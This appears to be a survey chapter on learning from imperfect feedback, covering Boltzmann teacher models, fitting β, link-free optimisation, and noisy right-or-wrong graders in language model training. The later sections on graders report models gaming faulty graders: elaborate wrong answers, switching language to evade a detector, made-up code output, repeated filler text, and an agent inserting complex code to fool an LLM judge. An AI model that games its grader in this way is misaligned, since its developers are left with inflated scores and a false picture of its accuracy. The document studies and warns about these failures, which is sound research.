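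The argument applies only when a person's average shortfall is all we know about them, which excludes many predictable mistakes. With two options and β = 1, a Boltzmann teacher's average shortfall peaks at 0.28, when the gap between the options is about 1.3, and then falls toward zero as the gap grows. A teacher who reverses 10% of answers loses a tenth of the gap on average, however large it is. At a gap of 10, that teacher loses an average of 1 point per choice, while the Boltzmann teacher loses less than a thousandth of a point.

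*Human irrationality* (2021) tests the effect of wrongly assuming that a person follows the Boltzmann model, using simulated people who act in an environment instead of comparing clips. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away, and the program infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. Across many environments, this wrong assumption did much more damage than the irrationality itself, and some irrational people were easier to learn from than rational ones if the program had a correct model of how they decided. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the stronger claim that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, a program that relies on it can't recover the correct reward from their behaviour alone.

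### Estimating the sensitivity

One response is to keep the Boltzmann model but measure β instead of assuming it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) told each person which reward function to follow, then chose the β that best explained the person's answers. In simulated grid worlds, estimating β from 20 such pieces of feedback worked about as well as using the true β. A default β of 1 did much worse when the simulated person was very unreliable.

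Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues prove three results that help explain why. If the teacher never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains among the best explanations at any assumed β. A higher assumed β makes the program more confident. If the teacher does choose a worse option, the probability that the true reward function gives that choice shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if the chosen clip is worse by 2 points, the probability is 12% at β = 1 but one in 22,000 at β = 5. The advice to underestimate β when in doubt is consistent with the risk that Griffith and colleagues saw in overestimating C.

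These results matter less for programs that can rescale their rewards to make up for a wrong β. Ghosal and colleagues' program couldn't do this freely because it chose among 1,000 reward functions, but a neural network often can. If it assumes β = 1 and the true value is 2, it can learn rewards twice as large, which rank every policy in the same order. Rescaling can't help if β varies between teachers, kinds of feedback or individual comparisons. For this reason, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one comparison to the next, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. In their follow-up study, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β in each comparison and set it to zero for features they assume the person ignored.

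Ghosal and colleagues also found that a fitted β improved learning when people had systematic biases, both in simulation and in a study with real people. This appears to conflict with *Human irrationality*, but that paper's program always assumed β = 10, so some of the damage may have come from a β that was too high and not from the Boltzmann form itself. A fitted β lets the program give less weight to a biased teacher's feedback, but it doesn't identify the bias. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration is hard to use in practice, because the designer must give people a known reward function to follow before asking about the unknown one.

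### Learning without a known link

The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In the Boltzmann model, it is the logistic function. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the link function. At each step, the program makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and runs both versions. The teacher compares the results N times, and the majority decides whether the program moves the parameters toward the change or away from it. The program never estimates the size of the difference in reward.

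The method still assumes that the teacher's probability of preferring an option rises steadily with that option's advantage in reward, equals one half when the gap in reward is zero, and is symmetric between the two options. The probability must also change smoothly, with a positive slope σ′(0) at a gap of zero. The Boltzmann model meets these conditions, and so does the mixture that Christiano and colleagues used. A teacher with a constant 10% error rate doesn't, because the probability jumps from 10% to 90% as the gap crosses zero, although such a teacher is easier to learn from on close choices. Inverted teachers fail the first condition. So do teachers whose errors depend on what they are looking at, since their answers depend on more than the gap in reward.

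If the policy's average reward also changes smoothly with its parameters, Zhang and Ying prove that the program approaches a stationary policy, one where the slope of the average reward is zero. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected slope is at most

√d × [ √(H/T) + 1/( √σ′(0) · N^(1/4) ) + √ε ],

where d is the number of parameters, H is the length of an episode and T is the number of updates. The last term, ε, is the smallest difference between two policies that the teacher can reliably detect. It shrinks if the teacher judges larger batches of episodes at once, but Zhang and Ying note that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. A stationary policy may also be far from the best one, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound.

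In experiments, they used only one comparison per update and started every method from a policy trained on expert data. They compared Sign-SZPO with ZPG, their earlier method, which assumes a logistic link. When the teacher's link was logistic, ZPG scored 1,734 on a simulated running task and Sign-SZPO scored 1,589. When the link was linear, ZPG's score fell to 1,346 and Sign-SZPO's to 1,542. The same change on a hopping task lowered ZPG's score from 3,079 to 2,831 and Sign-SZPO's from 3,055 to 3,006. A method that first learned a reward function scored below 200 throughout, even with the correct link, so the wrong link can't be the main reason for its failure.

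### What still counts as optimal

These models don't assume that the teacher knows the best action. Christiano and colleagues' contractors couldn't have controlled a simulated robot's joints, but they could recognise the better of two attempts. Ties are also no longer a problem, because the models predict an even split between two equally good options.

The models use a different fixed standard, a reward function that stays the same across all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Boltzmann teachers depart from this standard only by chance, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most of this reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the limiting case, where, as β grows,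 every answer becomes a strict constraint that rules out all reward functions that rank the two clips the other way. Even with unlimited answers, several reward functions can still fit if the answers all come from one environment, and these may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

The fixed reward function also reflects the teacher's own preferences. If someone who doesn't know about a robot arm's joint limits always prefers the short, unsafe path, their answers fit a single reward function perfectly, with a very high β. A program that estimates β from these answers alone will treat this person as an excellent teacher and learn to take the unsafe path.

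## Right-or-wrong labels in the training of language models

Developers now use right-or-wrong labels to train language models, which are programs that write text. The model writes an answer, a teacher marks it right or wrong, and training makes answers like the ones marked "right" more likely. The teacher may be a person, a program or another language model.

People usually compare two answers, and a reward model trained on their choices supplies the reward, as in the earlier work on simulated robots. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains, developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In some projects, people instead say whether an answer is correct.

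In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier, or grader, supplies the labels. For a maths problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. Where no simple check exists, a language model can act as the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and their effects on training.

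### A label on a whole answer

A label in Advise applies to one action in one state, while a label in language model training applies to a whole answer. The answer may be thousands of words long, and every word shares the credit or blame. If two mistakes in a calculation cancel out, a grader that checks only the final number rewards both mistakes.

In language model training, the label is also the reward, so the model is trained to earn the label itself. Praise can't trap it in a loop like the one in the corridor, because each answer gets a single label at the end. But in Pac-Man, the game's points could outweigh a false label, while a language model usually has no second, trusted reward, so it is trained on the grader's mistakes as if they were correct.

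Standard RLVR also has no equivalent of C. It treats the grader as always correct, which is the strict form of the expert-consistent assumption. The assumption can fail when a right answer differs from the expected one, as when the Pac-Man oracle marked winning moves "wrong". Similarly, a grader whose reference answer is "1/2" may reject "0.5". In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

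### Errors at constant rates

Suppose that wrong answers pass at rate p and right answers fail at rate q. Let r be the true label, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer gets a label of 1 with probability 1 − q, and a wrong answer gets one with probability p. One formula covers both cases:

expected label = p + (1 − p − q) r.

The first term is the same for every answer, so it can't change their ranking. The factor 1 − p − q is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. If it is positive, right answers still earn more. If it is zero, the labels carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

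A grader with C = 0.8 for both kinds of answer mislabels 20% of each (p = q = 0.2), so the expected label is 0.2 + 0.6r. The average label is 0.8 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. Right answers still rank higher on average, but the gap is 40% smaller than with a perfect grader.

The teacher's error rates on good and bad actions can differ, whereas in Advise they had to be equal. A lenient teacher who approves of 95% of good actions and 40% of bad ones still approves of good actions more often, by 55 percentage points. A training method that compares answers with one another is unaffected by the leniency.

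The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes such a comparison. It samples several answers to one problem, subtracts their average label from each label, and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes p. The division widens the gap between right and wrong answers, but by less when the labels are more evenly mixed. If a quarter of the answers in a large group are right, the gap is 2.31 with a perfect grader and averages 1.26 with the C = 0.8 grader, which is 45% less.

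Real graders differ widely in how often they err and in which direction. The table gives three sets of error rates that Gupta and Joshi report. The first two come from MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed (p) | Right answers failed (q) | Gap (1 − p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
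| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

### Training with random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sign of the gap determines the direction of learning. They trained a small language model on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the grader's verdicts at fixed rates, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

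| Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Gap | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever the gap was positive and collapsed when it was negative. In Rad and colleagues' theory, any positive gap leads to the same final accuracy, and grading errors only slow the model down. Their runs stopped after 1,410 updates, too early to confirm this. By then, the models trained with a gap of 0.3 had improved less than half as much as the model trained with a perfect grader.

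Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance of wrong labels in a model trained on 374 short Python problems. Their program treated all the answers to a problem as a group and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. The model's average score late in training was 0.890 with a perfect grader. Reversing up to 20% of the groups changed this by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02, but performance dropped substantially at 40%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

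Reversing the labels of whole groups also seemed to do less harm than reversing the labels of single answers. At a noise rate of 10%, the best scores averaged 0.891 with whole groups and 0.864 with single answers, although the 0.864 comes from only two runs. Reversing a whole group inverts its ranking, but the next round of training on the same problem will probably correct the error. Reversing labels separately scrambles the ranking within a group.

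The program chose its errors at random on every visit, so the experiment doesn't cover a grader that repeats the same mistake because its reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang tested that case, using a model's own mistakes as references. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

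Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though the share of correct rewards still exceeded the share of reversed ones by 0.4.

### A grader that favours elaborate wrong answers

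The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a grader passes 90% of right answers, 95% of wrong answers that are elaborate, and 5% of wrong answers that are plain. Before training, 40% of the model's answers are right, 5% are wrong and elaborate, and 55% are wrong and plain.

Of these answers, the elaborate wrong ones have the highest expected label, even though the grader performs well overall. It passes 12.5% of all wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, a gap of 0.775 between its pass rates for right and wrong answers. Its verdict is correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the grader with C = 0.8.

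In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of every kind of answer by e raised to that kind's expected label, then rescales the shares to sum to 100%.

| Round | Right | Elaborate and wrong | Plain and wrong | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 55% | 43.5% |
| 6 | 85.0% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 90.1% |
| 42 | 49.5% | 50.5% | under 0.1% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 94.9% | under 0.1% | 94.7% |

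Accuracy more than doubles at first, because right answers and elaborate wrong ones both replace plain wrong ones. Elaborate wrong answers then slowly replace the right ones, while the pass rate keeps rising. With the C = 0.8 grader, 96% of answers would be right after six rounds, and the share would keep rising toward 100%. A developer who compared the two graders before training would probably choose the one that eventually trains the model to give elaborate wrong answers.

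Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faults of this kind into a grader for sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors and a rule that failed correct answers in a particular format both delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Even when the grader failed every answer in English, the models eventually learned. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

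False passes were more harmful. When the grader accepted answers close to the true one, nearly every answer passed by about step 50 and learning stalled. When it accepted such answers on only one side of the true one, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse.

In another test, the grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader. The model could put "Certainly" in front of correct working, but with "python" it learned to write code and make up the output.

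Egashira and colleagues then tested many short phrases and checked whether answers containing each one were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse, while common phrases that went with better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear during training, so these faults did little harm.

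Occasionally using a perfect grader as a second, trusted signal helped, as expected. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases, the models still kept the triggering behaviour and combined it with correct reasoning.

Graders that nobody has deliberately broken have similar faults. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many language models used as graders, including GPT-4o, mark responses as correct even when they contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run with such a grader, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

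*Gaia2* (2026) describes a case very similar to the elaborate wrong answers. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its outputs, which led the language model grading them to mark wrong answers as correct. Adding a style check stopped this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching graders for such faults before training starts.

Models don't always learn to exploit faulty labels. In an experiment by C. Zhang that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The share of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps.

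### Correcting for known error rates

If wrong answers pass at a constant rate p and right answers fail at a constant rate q, a developer who knows both rates can correct the labels on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts p from each label and divides by 1 − p − q. With p = q = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.33 and a fail as −0.33, so right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. With p = q = 0.45, a pass counts as 5.5 and a fail as −4.5. The averages are still correct, but individual labels are much noisier.

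GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this correction if it is applied first. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it afterwards. Their second method needs only q. It weights a pass by q and a fail by q − 1, so the average push on right answers is zero and wrong answers become less likely.

They tested the second method with a rule-based maths grader. They estimated q by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers the grader had marked wrong. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

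| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model as grader | Rules and rechecks | Rechecks and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction improved on the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking without the correction did worse than the rules for three of the four models. The language model was the worst grader in every row, and training with it left the Llama model less accurate than before.

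Cai and colleagues also simulated a grader that passed 20% of wrong answers and failed either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. The grader passed right answers more often than wrong ones in every format, but uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, so training settings may explain part of this difference.

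Knowing the error rates isn't enough if the errors follow the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang found that the second correction failed on their wrong references even when it used the true rates. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either method on a fault that the model can exploit.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If a coin toss decides each label, p and q are both 0.5 and the gap is zero, so the formula predicts no learning. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points under these conditions. But Shao and colleagues found, in a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, even when the reward favoured wrong answers.

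Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the model. They argue that clipping amplifies behaviour the model already shows, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the effect of clipping is too small for a model to learn from, that stronger models benefit more, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

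*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The format of the test questions probably also made Qwen's starting accuracy look too low. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's layers to find how uninformative rewards activate memorised answers.

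*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later trained an OLMo-2 model on an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random text instead of a problem, with coin tosses deciding the rewards. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, a gain that memorised problems can't fully explain. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The model could apparently do much of the maths already, and training made it use that ability more often.

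As with the Pac-Man labels that called every move good, a higher score after training doesn't prove that the labels contained useful judgements.

### When annotators disagree

For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, three human experts judged whether each answer was correct. They agreed unanimously on 61% of answers at first and on 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. If each annotator is independently right with probability C, all three agree with probability C³ + (1 − C)³, so these figures correspond to C values of about 0.85 and 0.91. But the clearer instructions removed some of the disagreement, so that part probably came from annotators understanding the task differently rather than from random errors.

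Agreement is lower on matters of taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the original human labels with new ones made by a language model with human guidance. The two sets matched on 87% of uncontroversial preferences and 77% of potentially controversial ones. A more elaborate procedure raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

*How Humans Help LLMs* describes the common assumption that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, and everyone answers accurately. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this split gives the short answer a reward 0.41 higher than the detailed one. If the split were 95 to 5, the difference would be 2.94. A language model that only maximises the reward will choose the short answer in both cases, so the minority never gets the answer it prefers.

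In practice, a reward model's scores may not even reflect that the first preference is weaker. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Annotators can also rarely express indifference, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out, so for many datasets they have to choose between answers they consider equally good.

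Research on noisy preferences in 2024 mostly tried to limit the damage from bad data. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adjusts the loss to account for preferences that flip at random, much as Cai and colleagues later did for right-or-wrong labels. It did better than ordinary DPO and a simpler correction in tests that included a Llama 2 model. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) studied poor answers as well as wrong preferences, and found that lower-quality text in an earlier training stage also weakened DPO.

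Correcting for random flips can hide legitimate disagreement. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a detailed one. If a developer treats the 40% as mistaken, the corrected share for the short answer is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8), or 100%. The correction removes the minority's preference from the data, even though nobody gave a wrong label.
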